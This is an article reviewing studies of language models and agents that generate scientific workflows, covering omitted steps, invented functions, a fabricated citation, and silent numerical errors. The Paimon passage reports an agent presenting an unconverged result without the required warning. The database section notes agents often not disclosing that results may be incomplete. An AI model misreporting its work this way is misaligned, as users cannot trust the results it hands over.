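In the bacterial genome task, the later prompts left out analyses that the first one included. The plain instruction was to "identify plasmid replicons, detect integron structures, and find insertion sequences". The role prompt instead requested a workflow to annotate the genome, evaluate the annotation, and format and display the results. The step-by-step prompt covered genes and two kinds of RNA, but not plasmids, integrons or insertion sequences. GPT-4o's last workflow accordingly lacked the tools for them, and the researchers called the resulting annotation structurally incomplete. They also noted that the workflow used BUSCO, which estimates completeness and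 is not part of the tutorial, but the step-by-step prompt had included the instruction to "check annotation completeness". After three prompts the workflow still relied on tools that Galaxy didn't have, and the researchers judged it only partially correct.

The study did not test the role and the fact about the labels separately, so it cannot show whether a role helps. That would require one prompt that adds only the role, another that adds only the fact, and several runs of each. The researchers' advice to workflow developers has a similar weakness. They credit a step-by-step prompt with leading GPT-4o to assess, clean and reassess the reads in the quality-control task, but in their results GPT-4o follows that order after the plain instruction.

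They acknowledge several other limits. The sample was small, and deciding when to try another prompt took judgement. For instance, they report no second prompt for DeepSeek-V3 on the bacterial genome, although its workflow also contained an unavailable tool. They also note that their tasks were well documented. Public tutorials are probably in the models' training data, so omissions may be more common in the less familiar analyses that researchers need help with.

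### Wording and information

Other studies have come closer to separating the effect of a request's phrasing from the effect of its content. In *Do Large Language Models Speak Scientific Workflows?*, Yildiz and Peterka (2024) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 on workflow systems for supercomputers. They wrote each request in five ways, changing the style, the order or the amount of technical detail. No version was consistently best, and even a prompt that named the functions to use did not always help.

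They then added one example file to the original request for a configuration file. The example was for a simple workflow with two tasks, while the request was for three, so the model couldn't just copy it. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The example raised the four models' average scores from 34–45 to 84–92. BLEU doesn't test whether a file works, but the gain is far larger than run-to-run variation could explain. In one case o3 had written `inputs` and `outputs` where the system expects `inports` and `outports`, and with the example it produced a correct file.

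In *Prompt-based bioinformatic pipeline generation for a multi-step metaviral workflow*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the scripts that the models wrote. Their pipeline has six tasks, including trimming reads, assembling them into viral genomes, checking the assembly and identifying the viruses. They tested it on simulated reads from 12 known viral genomes so they could check the output, and counted the pipeline as failed if any task failed.

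Ma and colleagues compared a request written as one paragraph with a structured version that gave the inputs, outputs, tools and example commands for each task. With the paragraph, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 failed often. The structured prompt came too late to test on ChatGPT-3.5, but the other three models succeeded with it in 90% to 100% of attempts on nearly every task. The paragraph also contained a few examples, so the comparison is partly a test of layout, but the structured version defined each task more fully. Users need to know most of the workflow already to write such a prompt, and Ma and colleagues say they designed it for people with some background in bioinformatics and coding.

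In their experiments on single tasks, extra detail in the prompt made genome assembly more reliable. The plainest prompt asked for little more than an assembly, and the failures were largely due to a missing setting, the assembly program's metaviral mode, which is meant for mixtures of viruses. The more detailed prompts steered the model towards that mode. ChatGPT-3.5 failed most often with the plainest prompt and succeeded every time with a hint and an example command. The GPT-4 models succeeded 96% to 100% of the time when the prompt included the example.

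Extra detail helped less with the last task, where the script has to build a reference database and use it to identify the viruses. In 50 runs per condition, a hint raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 10% to 54%. The rates for two versions of GPT-4 rose from 18% to 38% and from 18% to 24%. The newest version's rate fell from 84% to 74%, but that is a difference of only five runs and could be due to chance. A hint apparently can't replace the ability to write a script with several commands that depend on each other.

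Ma and colleagues asked ChatGPT models for commands for six virus-analysis programs released between 2021 and 2024. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o struggled with the more recent programs, but both were nearly always right once the researchers attached each program's instructions. ChatGPT-5 did well without the instructions. Some newer models also needed less structure. ChatGPT-4.5 and ChatGPT-4.1-mini completed 80% to 90% of the pipelines from the paragraph alone. Ma and colleagues did not assess whether the results were biologically correct, so they could have missed a setting that was valid but unsuitable for a real sample.

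Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of giving a language model expert knowledge, in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*. In their system, the model fills in a form with the populations, chromosomes and genome regions the user wants, and ordinary code builds the workflow from the form. Experts wrote five short documents for the model to consult. One lists the codes for human populations, such as GBR for "British", and another gives the coordinates of genes.

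The researchers ran the same 150 requests with and without these documents, and counted an answer as right only if every field was right:

| Model | No documents (%) | Codes and coordinates only (%) | All five documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.4 | 70.7 | 62.0 |

Most of the gain came from two lookup documents. They helped most when the request only implied what it needed, for example by mentioning breast cancer susceptibility without naming the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. On 30 such requests, the models got 0% to 10% right without the documents and 63% to 87% with all of them. The task is narrow, and the documents contain many of the exact values the scoring requires, so the gain would probably be smaller for a workflow whose settings nobody can list in advance. But the experts write the documents once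 and every later user benefits, whereas the fact about chromosome labels in Alam and Roy's prompt helped with a single request.

In the table, GPT-4.1-mini did worse with all five documents than with two. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), a more general study of incomplete prompts, reports a similar effect using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. Putting every requirement into one prompt hurt performance, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. Users therefore can't rely on writing down everything that might matter to prevent omissions. When the prompt left out some requirements, models often guessed them correctly, but not consistently, and performance on these was more likely to get worse after a model update than performance on stated requirements.

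### Why models leave things out

Some omissions occur because the model has not seen the data. An agent can inspect the data. Yang and colleagues also instruct theirs to search Galaxy's live tool catalogue and read each tool's specification before connecting any steps. GPT-4o had only a file name and could not check whether Galaxy offered Trackster.

Other omissions come from gaps in what the model knows. The experiments with documentation support this fairly directly, since the same models succeeded once they had the instructions for a new tool. Yildiz and Peterka suspect that such gaps also explain their results, because the models did better on the widely used system ADIOS2 than on two less common ones. But they did not examine the training data.

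Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the strand column. Before requesting that workflow, Alam and Roy asked GPT-4o how annotation files record which strand a gene is on, and they rated its background answers as generally accurate. GPT-4o may have left out the sixth column even though it could have identified it if asked. They repeatedly describe GPT-4o's answers as concise and DeepSeek-V3's as verbose, so some of the difference between the models could come from the length of their answers. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by asking GPT-4o afterwards which column to use, or whether the chromosome labels in the two files match.

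Defaults may cause omissions in another way, though this is also conjecture. Tutorials and example commands usually mention only the settings that the reader has to change. A model that learned from them would often have seen commands without the values they depend on, and might write commands the same way. The original author may have checked that the defaults suited the data, but the command doesn't show this. Researchers could test the idea by comparing how often models specify a setting when its documentation states the default and when it doesn't.

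## Generic answers and invented functions

When a model lacks a fact, it may substitute something that would be right in a more common case. A reader can overlook this more easily than a missing step. A generic answer is one that fits the usual case of a task but not the user's own data, instrument or platform. In code, it may be a function name borrowed from a better-known library, a tool that has a newer replacement, or an option that sounds right but has never existed.

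### Why rare systems cause trouble

A language model writes code by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given the text so far. Its training text contains many examples of each common call to a popular library, so the most likely continuation is usually a real function. The training text has few examples for a rare library, and the most likely continuation may be a function from other software that does a similar job. Unless the model can look the function up or run the code, it can't check whether the function exists.

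Workflow systems are rare in public code. Sänger and colleagues searched GitHub, a website that hosts public code, for projects created before September 2021, when ChatGPT's training data ended. They found between 352 and 1,900 projects that mentioned each workflow system by name. In late 2023, GitHub had more than 3.9 million projects in Java and 2.2 million in Python. Although the counts come from different dates, each language had more than a thousand times as many projects as any of the workflow systems.

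Larger models can have more trouble with uncommon languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) covers TLA+, a little-used language for specifying how a computer system should behave. It reports that larger models had a stronger tendency to use mainstream syntax, and attributes this to common languages taking up a greater share of their capacity. The explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the models' internals.

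### ChatGPT and researchers' own workflows

The 2023 study by Sänger and colleagues, published in a journal as *A qualitative assessment of using ChatGPT as large language model* (2024), gives several early examples. It involved four experts, one in bioinformatics and three in Earth observation. The researchers deleted the comments from the experts' five workflows so that ChatGPT could not simply repeat them, then asked it to explain each workflow.

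The experts gave ChatGPT's descriptions of each workflow's research area and aim a mean score of 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT found every step in three of the five workflows. It did worse when asked what research questions the workflows could help answer. The experts accepted 10 of its 15 suggestions.

The exception was a workflow that tracks changes in the ground cover of European grasslands. The abbreviation FNF in its code stands for "fold and fill", but ChatGPT expanded it as "fraction of non-forest" and described the workflow as a study of forests. It identified only four of the six steps, and the expert rated its description of the input data 2. "Fraction of non-forest" is a reasonable guess for satellite data, and a new team member might well have believed it. The researchers point out that this workflow relies on its developers' own scripts, whereas the others mostly call established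 tools that ChatGPT's training data could have covered.

Next, the researchers asked ChatGPT to replace two tools in a gene activity workflow: fastp, which trims reads, and STAR, which aligns them to the genome. ChatGPT listed ten alternatives for each, and the bioinformatics expert accepted them all, even though STAR itself was on the list of alternatives to STAR. But the expert objected that the list had Bowtie instead of its successor, Bowtie2. ChatGPT then recommended Bowtie as one of the two best replacements, although it isn't specialised for RNA. RNA reads often join pieces of a gene that lie far apart in the genome, which aligners for DNA reads aren't designed to handle.

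ChatGPT then rewrote the workflow once for each of four replacements, and none of the four versions was correct:

| Replacement | Did it run? | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmomatic for fastp | Yes | No polyG trimming |
| Cutadapt for fastp | No | Two invalid parameters, no adapter sequences, no polyG trimming |
| HISAT2 for STAR | No | Indexing and alignment wrongly connected, strand setting ignored |
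| Bowtie for STAR | No | Indexing and alignment wrongly connected |

PolyG trimming matters because some sequencing machines record a missing signal as the letter G, so a read can end in a string of false Gs. ChatGPT disclosed that the Trimmomatic version ran without this step, but said that neither Trimmomatic nor Cutadapt supported it. According to the expert, both do, although Trimmomatic needs some extra code. A user who believed ChatGPT would have accepted an avoidable loss of quality.

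Bowtie saves its genome index as several files whose names begin the same way, and the alignment command needs that shared prefix. ChatGPT's script instead passed it a list of all the files in a directory. ChatGPT may have carried over the use of a directory from the original workflow, which used STAR, an aligner that keeps its index in one. The expert repaired the Bowtie version within the 20 minutes allowed, but could not repair the HISAT2 version.

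In the last part of the study, the researchers removed the final steps from two workflows and asked ChatGPT to restore the next step, in three variations. None of the results ran. The expert quickly corrected the two bioinformatics versions, which mainly had syntax errors. The grassland version needed a new analysis script, and ChatGPT's script called `autoTrend`, a function that doesn't exist in the library it was supposed to come from. It also set up a Python environment for a script written in R. The Earth observation expert could not fix it in 20 minutes, and described ChatGPT's overall plan as "very generic".

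ChatGPT also needed an explicit instruction to use version 2 of the Nextflow language, even though the workflow in the prompt was already written in it. An example in the prompt therefore isn't always enough to stop a model from using an older version.

One expert judged all the tool replacements, and GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the failure counts are weak evidence of how often current models fail. But later models have made the same kinds of mistake.

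### Function names borrowed from other systems

Yildiz and Peterka first released their study in 2024, but the results for o3 and the three other models come from a 2025 revision. They gave the models three kinds of task. For configuration, a model writes a file listing the workflow's tasks and the data they exchange. For annotation, it adds a workflow system's function calls to an existing program, and for translation, it converts an annotated program from one system to another.

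They ran each test five times and compared the output with reference code. The table gives the BLEU scores, averaged over the four models. A dash marks a combination they did not test, usually because the system has no equivalent task.

| Target system | Configuration | Annotation | Translation into the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADIOS2 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| PyCOMPSs | – | 55.5 | 51.0 |
| Parsl | – | 38.0 | 27.6 |
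| Henson | 25.0 | 34.2 | 28.0 |
| Wilkins | 34.4 | – | – |

The models did best with ADIOS2 and PyCOMPSs, which Yildiz and Peterka describe as well documented. With Henson, they often made up functions. A program that shares an integer through Henson should call `henson_save_int`, but o3 wrote `henson_put` and Gemini wrote `henson_declare_variable`, neither of which exists. When Llama translated a program from ADIOS2 to Henson, it mostly kept the ADIOS2 functions and replaced "adios" with "henson" in their names. Gemini's translation had the right calls for sharing data and signalling that the data were ready, but it invented others for starting up and shutting down.

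In one configuration test, the OpenAI model also invented a source. It cited a document called "Wilkins Workflow System Documentation" and gave the address of a personal blog. A user could mistake such a reference for evidence that the configuration file was right.

Rarity explains the Henson results better than the Parsl results. Parsl resembles PyCOMPSs, and its lower scores came partly from models adding components that the request had not mentioned. Scores also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. For annotation with PyCOMPSs, Gemini scored 89, while Llama scored 10 because it omitted several required calls.

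One wrong function name can stop a program but barely lowers its BLEU score, while harmless extra lines lower the score a lot. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) found that CodeBLEU, a related measure designed for code, frequently gave high scores to incorrect code. These scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how many programs would work.

### Inventions that stop the run, and ones that don't

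An invented function is usually easy to detect, because the program fails when it reaches the call. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) matches each kind of invention in Python with the error it raises. An invented library raises a "module not found" error, an invented function raises an attribute or import error, and an invented parameter raises a type error. The message often names the faulty item, so a model that receives it has a good chance of fixing it.

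*TrustedCode* (2026) tested a model on Why3, a specialised system for proving that programs are correct, and traced about half the errors to gaps in the model's knowledge of the system. In a function for absolute values, the model didn't know that real numbers need their own operator, but it fixed this promptly after an error. It used all ten permitted attempts on a function that adds up a list of numbers.

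Identifiers are more dangerous, since a wrong one may still be a valid identifier for something else. In *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, Forero (2026) tested six free chatbots in January 2025. Confabulations, which many people call hallucinations, are plausible but false answers. One task was to convert the everyday names of 100 human genes into their identifiers in Ensembl, a genome database. On average, the chatbots got 5% right.

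Most of the wrong answers were real identifiers of other genes. For the gene ZNF267, Grok gave ENSG00000169194, which belongs to IL13. A workflow that used this identifier to look up ZNF267 in a table of gene counts would report IL13's counts as ZNF267's, with no error. Some of the other identifiers did not exist, such as the one ChatGPT gave for ANKS6. A lookup with that identifier would find nothing, which is easier to notice, although a workflow that drops unmatched genes could hide the failure.

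Forero also asked the same six chatbots for an R script to draw a volcano plot, a chart of how much each gene's activity changed and how strong the statistical evidence is. All six scripts ran and produced the expected figure. This suggests that asking a model for a program that looks up identifiers in Ensembl would be safer than letting it supply them from memory, though Forero did not test this. R's plotting functions appear in many tutorials, whereas the identifier of an obscure gene is an arbitrary number that may have appeared only a few times in the model's training data.

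Forero tested small or free models that companies have since replaced, but newer ones also have trouble recalling codes. In the genetics experiment by Balis and colleagues, some requests used ordinary names for populations, such as "British". Working from memory, GPT-4.1-mini got 37% of these requests right, GPT-5.4 got 70% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 80%. With the lookup documents, all three got 100%.

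### What examples and documentation repair

A lookup table works so well because the model only has to copy the right entry. The example file that more than doubled average scores in Yildiz and Peterka's configuration test probably helped in a similar way. Without it, o3 also invented `command` and `dependencies` fields for Wilkins. But Yildiz and Peterka tried examples only for configuration, so their results don't show whether an example would have prevented the invented Henson functions.

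*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested documentation on functions in popular Python libraries. The researchers chose 270 changes made after December 2023, which were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, accounted for 118 of them. One change removed SciPy's `histogram` function and directed users to NumPy's.

The researchers asked 11 models for a short program using each new or changed function. When the prompt contained only a summary of the change, the models tried to follow it in about 75% of the programs, and 43% of those ran. Adding the function's full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Prompts that made the model reason first or check its own code added about 11 percentage points. Some models kept using the old function even though the prompt described its replacement. The models tested,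 which included GPT-4o mini and CodeLlama, are well behind current ones.

A model can still fail when it has the right documentation. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 the documentation for exactly the functions each task required. Its success rate on the first attempt rose from 30% to 39% on one set of tasks and from 27% to 38% on another. Ma and colleagues got much better results by attaching instructions, but they asked for single commands. A program also has to combine functions correctly, and a description of each function may not explain how.

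In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, with both documentation and automatic checks. Their system first lists the libraries a task needs and searches the web for their official documentation. It extracts working import statements and short examples, which the model uses to write its program. The system then compiles the program, installs missing packages and compares the code with the documentation. If it finds a fault, the model tries again.

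On 300 tasks, GPT-5 made 168 library errors when given only the request and 104 with the full system. Invented libraries fell from 28 to 11, and outdated ones from 49 to 31. Wrong import paths, where the code imports a real function from the wrong part of a library, fell only from 35 to 31. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3 with one component of the system removed at a time. It made 114 errors with the full system, 149 without the final comparison and 177 without the documentation, so the documentation helped most.

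Even with documentation, GPT-5 still invented libraries, though in at most 11 of the 300 programs. The tasks used fast-changing frameworks for building AI applications, which have far more users than Henson or Wilkins. The researchers also counted a program as correct if it compiled, without running it on any data. OpenAI has since released newer models, which might do better. A test closer to scientific work would give current agents a rarely used workflow system and its documentation, then count the functions they invent.

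Agents can also inspect the library itself. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) explains that a model that calls a library directly must either inspect its code or reconstruct its functions from memory. An agent that searched Henson's source code would quickly find that it contains no `henson_put`.

Recent agents can also work around a language they rarely see. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents on obscure languages such as Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight symbols. The strongest agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used a familiar language to write programs that generated the obscure code. This is good evidence that current agents can handle a rare language when they can test their work against known answers. A test run of the grassland workflow would have exposed `autoTrend`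 immediately but would not have revealed what FNF stands for.

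## Workflows that run and give wrong results

In 2026, several groups looked for silent errors in physics, materials science and engineering workflows by checking results against hand calculations, published results or programs written by experts. The errors they found were in the physics, a number, a sign, a file passed between two steps, or a database query that returned too little data. The harm varied, and many departures from a request are harmless.

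### Benign, silent and loud errors

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort errors by their effect on the result. Their field is molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. The time step is the simulated time between one calculation and the next, in femtoseconds (fs), or millionths of a billionth of a second. Suppose a user asks for 2 fs:

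| Time step the agent sets | What happens | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | The run takes about twice as long, and the result is valid | Benign |
| 3 fs | The run finishes, but the thermodynamics are wrong | Silent |
| 10 fs | The run crashes immediately | Loud |

In a molecular dynamics simulation, the time step must be short enough to follow the vibrations of the atoms, and light atoms such as hydrogen vibrate fastest. If the step is slightly too long, the atoms gain or lose energy that they shouldn't, while the simulation still looks normal. If it is much too long, atoms overshoot into one another and the forces become enormous. The size of a mistake is therefore a poor guide to its harm. If the requested step is 2 femtoseconds (fs), 1 fs and 3 fs are equally far off, but 1 fs follows the vibrations more closely, while 3 fs can introduce energy errors.

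The safe limit on the timestep also depends on the simulation. Park and colleagues' procedure uses 2 fs in an early stage, where it gives hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, about three times their normal mass. It then restores the normal mass and shortens the timestep to 1 fs. An agent that kept 2 fs throughout could get wrong results without any error message, even though 2 fs was right for the earlier stage.

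Paimon, a system of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, calculated how fast lithium ions move through three liquid battery electrolytes. Of 30 complete runs, 22 had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same expert knowledge and tools passed 17 of 30 runs. It made silent errors in 12 and a loud error in one, so a user would have had a clear warning in only one of its 13 serious failures.

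Thirty runs of one task is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for the rate of silent errors is about 5% to 30% for Paimon and 25% to 58% for the single agent. The researchers did not try to optimise the single agent.

One of Paimon's silent errors was a missing warning. The procedure requires a longer simulation if a straight line fits the ions' movement too poorly. In several runs the fit fell just short. Paimon extended three of these runs and got a sound result. In three others it reported the unconverged number but told the user that the fit was inadequate, which the researchers counted as benign. In one run it reported the number without the warning. Paimon cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation, so the wording of the request may have contributed.

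Park and colleagues also tested the agent that writes scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program. One task was to measure how far lithium ions travel. The instructions required the agent to stop the whole system from drifting. The agent, which ran on the small model GPT-5-mini, apparently confused this with an option in the measurement command that subtracts the average movement of the selected atoms. The selected atoms were the lithium ions, so the option removed part of the movement the script was supposed to measure. All 100 scripts had valid syntax, but only one passed, and the other 99 all misused this option.

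A harder task, simulating copper atoms landing on a surface, failed more visibly. Experts graded five of the scripts that GPT-5.4 wrote for it and found two visible errors and no silent ones. A difficult simulation that crashes can be safer than an easy one that finishes with wrong results, because the agent or user knows to try again after a crash.

### The wrong equation

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher who had studied electrical engineering, but not heat transfer or fluid mechanics, built a simulation of a furnace with two AI assistants. In the furnace, methane flows over copper foil and leaves behind graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. One assistant ran GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, and the other ran Claude Opus 4.6.

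When the researcher requested the whole simulation in one prompt, neither assistant ever produced one that converged. Building it in six stages worked much better but also produced silent errors. Chiang and He use the term "false summit" for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but implements incorrect physics.

The main example concerns how the gas carries methane along the furnace. The gas enters at 300 K and heats up to 1,273 K, so it expands about fourfold and speeds up. Both assistants chose a ready-made component meant for gas of constant density. The component multiplies the gas's speed by its methane fraction and leaves out the density.

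As a simplified example, suppose the gas has a density of 4 and a speed of 1 at the inlet, and a density of 1 and a speed of 4 in the hot zone. Suppose also that nothing consumes methane and the gas doesn't mix.

| | Inlet | Hot zone | Methane fraction in the hot zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density × speed (correct) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Same as at the inlet |
| Speed alone (wrong) | 1 | 4 | A quarter of the inlet value |

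The correct equation keeps density × speed × methane fraction constant, so the fraction doesn't change. The wrong one leaves out density and keeps only speed × fraction constant. Because the speed has quadrupled, the fraction falls to a quarter of its original value, as though something had consumed the rest of the methane.

In the actual simulation, diffusion smoothed out nearly all of this effect and left a dip of less than 1%. But the dip looked like chemistry because it was centred on the copper foil, where a real reaction would use up methane. An attempt to suppress it made the error worse. Methane then fell to about 27% of its inlet value in the heated zone, which also looked like chemistry. Switching off the reaction exposes the error, since the methane fraction should then be the same at both ends of the furnace. With the corrected equation, the difference was below 0.01%.

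The researcher also tried prompts that included instructions from published work, such as the correct form of this equation. With these instructions, the last stage needed 2 prompts instead of 23 with GPT, and 4 instead of 11 with Claude. Silent errors still occurred, including a missing term in Claude's reaction model that a person found only by checking the equations.

The study covers one researcher, one furnace and 71 prompts, and the same researcher classified the failures. It explains well how such errors arise but can't establish how common they are.

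*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) covers a different kind of simulation, in which agents model how parts move through a factory. The agents produced 243 models, and 30 had silent errors. Apart from attempts that ran into a limit, every failure was silent. Half of the errors came from the same wrong assumption about a worker's break. The agent stopped the two machines for the break but did not stop the worker. A part waiting at a machine kept the worker assigned to it, so the program counted the break as work and reported that the worker was busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. Because one task produced half the errors, a different choice of tasks could easily have changed the overall rate.

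Newer models make similar mistakes on hard problems. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra on 85 tasks taken from scientific software. In one task, both models wrote code that ran but left out a rule for when to keep the previous time step. Reviewers examined 358 attempts, 125 of which had failed. The tasks came from the test's hardest set, so the failure rate is probably much lower for everyday requests.

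### A wrong number carried forward

Chiang and He use "silent drift" for an unchecked number or assumption that passes from one stage of development to the next. Their clearest case began in the third stage, when GPT set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45.

The furnace receives 100.5 cubic centimetres of gas per minute, measured at standard temperature and pressure. The pressure inside is about 1/950 of atmospheric pressure, so at 300 K the same gas fills about 105,000 cubic centimetres each minute. Dividing by 60 seconds and by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives the correct figure, 3.45 metres per second. The same calculation at 1,273 K gives 14.6 metres per second, so GPT may have used the temperature of the hot zone for the cold inlet.

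The third stage had a test with a numerical target, which was that the gas in the middle of the tube should move twice as fast as the gas at the inlet. The flow passed with speeds of 29.2 and 14.6, when the correct speeds were 6.9 and 3.45, because both pairs have the same ratio. The tests for the next two stages also used ratios and balances, such as whether the gas sped up in proportion to its expansion. A flow that is about four times too fast everywhere can pass those too. The researcher found the error in the sixth stage, 13 prompts after GPT introduced it.

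An omission can also go unnoticed until a later stage. GPT's first model for the fourth stage lacked the copper foil. Nothing in the first three stages depended on the foil, so its absence became apparent only when the gas did not flow around the place where the foil should have been.

### Signs and conventions

Some scientific results depend on conventions that a program can get wrong even when the rest of it is correct. Lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates the force between quarks on a grid of points in space and time, has many such conventions. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that turns a physicist's request into a program for these calculations. They tested it on 70 tasks and compared each result with that of a handwritten program run on the same data. The numbers had to agree to about one part in a trillion to count as a match.

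| Result | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the expert's program | 63 | 56 |
| Matched after one overall change of sign or similar convention | 3 | 3 |
| Did not match | 4 | 11 |

All 70 of the GPT-5.4 programs had valid syntax and completed a test run. Judged by execution, the agent had a perfect score.

To calculate how a particle travels, the program adds many terms, each with its own sign. Exchanging two identical quarks reverses the sign of a term. Suppose the right answer is 5 − 3 = 2. A program that reverses both signs gets −2, which a physicist can correct by multiplying by −1. A program that reverses only the second sign gets 8, and the right answer can't be recovered from that total alone.

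Reversing the sign of every number in a result is sometimes harmless. Physicists work out a particle's mass from how quickly a series of numbers shrinks, and −0.8, −0.4, −0.2 shrinks as quickly as 0.8, 0.4, 0.2. The reversal would cause errors if someone combined the series with another that used the opposite sign convention. For GPT-5.4, all three mismatches of this kind were simple changes of sign.

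All four mismatched results came from the 15 tasks on how baryons, such as the proton, respond to an outside influence. They passed the automatic checks and the test run, and only the comparison with the experts' programs revealed the mismatches. DeepSeek's 11 failures are more varied. Some programs arranged correct numbers in a different layout, while others used the wrong types of quark.

These rates depend heavily on the help the agent received. Experts wrote instructions for it, a separate tool constructed the formulas that are easiest to get wrong, and a physicist could review the plan before the agent wrote any code. When Gao and colleagues gave Claude Code only the documentation, it produced no working program for any of the 20 simplest tasks. With the expert help, most results were correct, but a few programs ran and gave wrong results.

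Conventions also change over time. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce an older paper on quarks. The paper specified the quark mass directly, but the agent used a modern formula with a parameter called κ (kappa). It later took the letter k in the paper to mean κ, when k actually stood for the strength of the force that binds quarks together. The agent's program therefore mixed two incompatible sets of parameters.

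### Files that the next step misreads

Each step of a workflow can be reasonable on its own and still produce a file that the next step misinterprets. *BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests of a system of four agents that plan, run, debug and check bioinformatics workflows. The agents used GPT-oss-120B, which anyone can download.

The workflow ended with an enrichment analysis of a list of genes. The script for this step required Entrez identifiers, which are numbers that a US government database assigns to genes, but the previous step had produced a mixture of gene names, human identifiers and mouse identifiers. For example, the human gene TP53 has the Entrez number 7157, and its mouse counterpart has 22059. A script that looks up human Entrez numbers would match 7157 but not "TP53" or 22059.

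If a list contains 100 genes and only 40 are in the expected form, a script that drops the rest will look for shared processes among those 40 and still produce a table with p-values. Su and colleagues report that their workflow completed every step, but that the mismatch undermined the scientific validity of its result. BioMaster had checked that each file existed and was not empty, and a mixed list of genes passes both checks.

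In the main test, with OpenAI's older model o1, BioMaster completed 47 of 49 tasks. A task counted as complete if its workflow ran to the end, and the researchers warn readers not to confuse this with scientific correctness. They compared four analyses with manually built workflows and found very similar results, so those four did not contain widespread errors. Five people without bioinformatics training also used BioMaster to group cells by their gene activity. Their results scored about 0.75 for agreement with an expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences came mainly from settings such as filtering thresholds.

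Park and colleagues found a similar problem between two of Paimon's agents. One agent ran a simulation, and another read its log file to choose which moment the next simulation should start from. The second agent made a wrong assumption about the log and chose the wrong moment. The researchers then required each agent to store its results with a description of their contents. Such errors disappeared in the runs they tested, which suggests that models can use this information well when they have it.

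A file can also lose information without changing its structure. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, one agent had to deliver simulation results to eight significant figures but exported them in a format that dropped some of the digits. The file had the right columns and number of rows, so it passed the agent's structural checks.

### Tool calls that return too little

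Agents often get their data from online databases, and a request can succeed while returning only part of what the user needs. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined this in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. The agent's request goes through a wrapper, a short program that translates it for the database's interface (API), which then queries the database. Information can be lost at any point on the way back.

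EMDB, one of the databases, holds more than 61,000 three-dimensional maps of molecules and cells, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000 records. If 5,000 records match a broad search, the agent receives 1,000 valid records and no error. It may present them as the full set, and the user has no reason to suspect that 4,000 are missing. Any count or average from the list will be wrong.

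Agents also make errors when values come without an explanation. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins attach to DNA, gives each site a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures how likely the signal is to be a false discovery. The agent read a score of 500, which means q is 10⁻⁵⁰, as a raw count. Another database, Expression Atlas, returned gene activity levels without units, leaving an agent to guess them.

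Singh and colleagues ran an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, on 198 test cases across 15 databases. They confirmed 91 failures by hand. Of these, 52 arose in the database's interface and 25 in the wrapper. Few came from the agent misreading a complete answer, so a better model would not have prevented most of them. It might, however, have flagged a search that returned exactly 1,000 records.

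The 91 failures are 46% of the cases, but the researchers wrote the cases to trigger likely problems they had found in the tools' documentation, so this figure does not measure how often ordinary requests fail. Many of the failures were missing fields, which matter only if the analysis needs them. In tests of single tools, the agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable database, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

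### Empty, odd and invented output

Some wrong results are strange enough that a scientist would stop and investigate. Qiu and colleagues' PRBench tests whether agents do the same. For each of 30 physics papers, the agent must write the programs from scratch and reproduce the published numbers. The researchers ran each of six combinations of model and agent software three times per paper.

The best of the six, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the method but 21% for the accuracy of its data. None fully reproduced a paper, which required more than 90% on each of four measures. The results date from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

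In one task, the agent was reconstructing a short laser pulse and left out a standard step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so the output covered a period with practically no light. In another task, the agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, and every value in the results became "not a number". In a third, its scripts ran without an error but produced no output.

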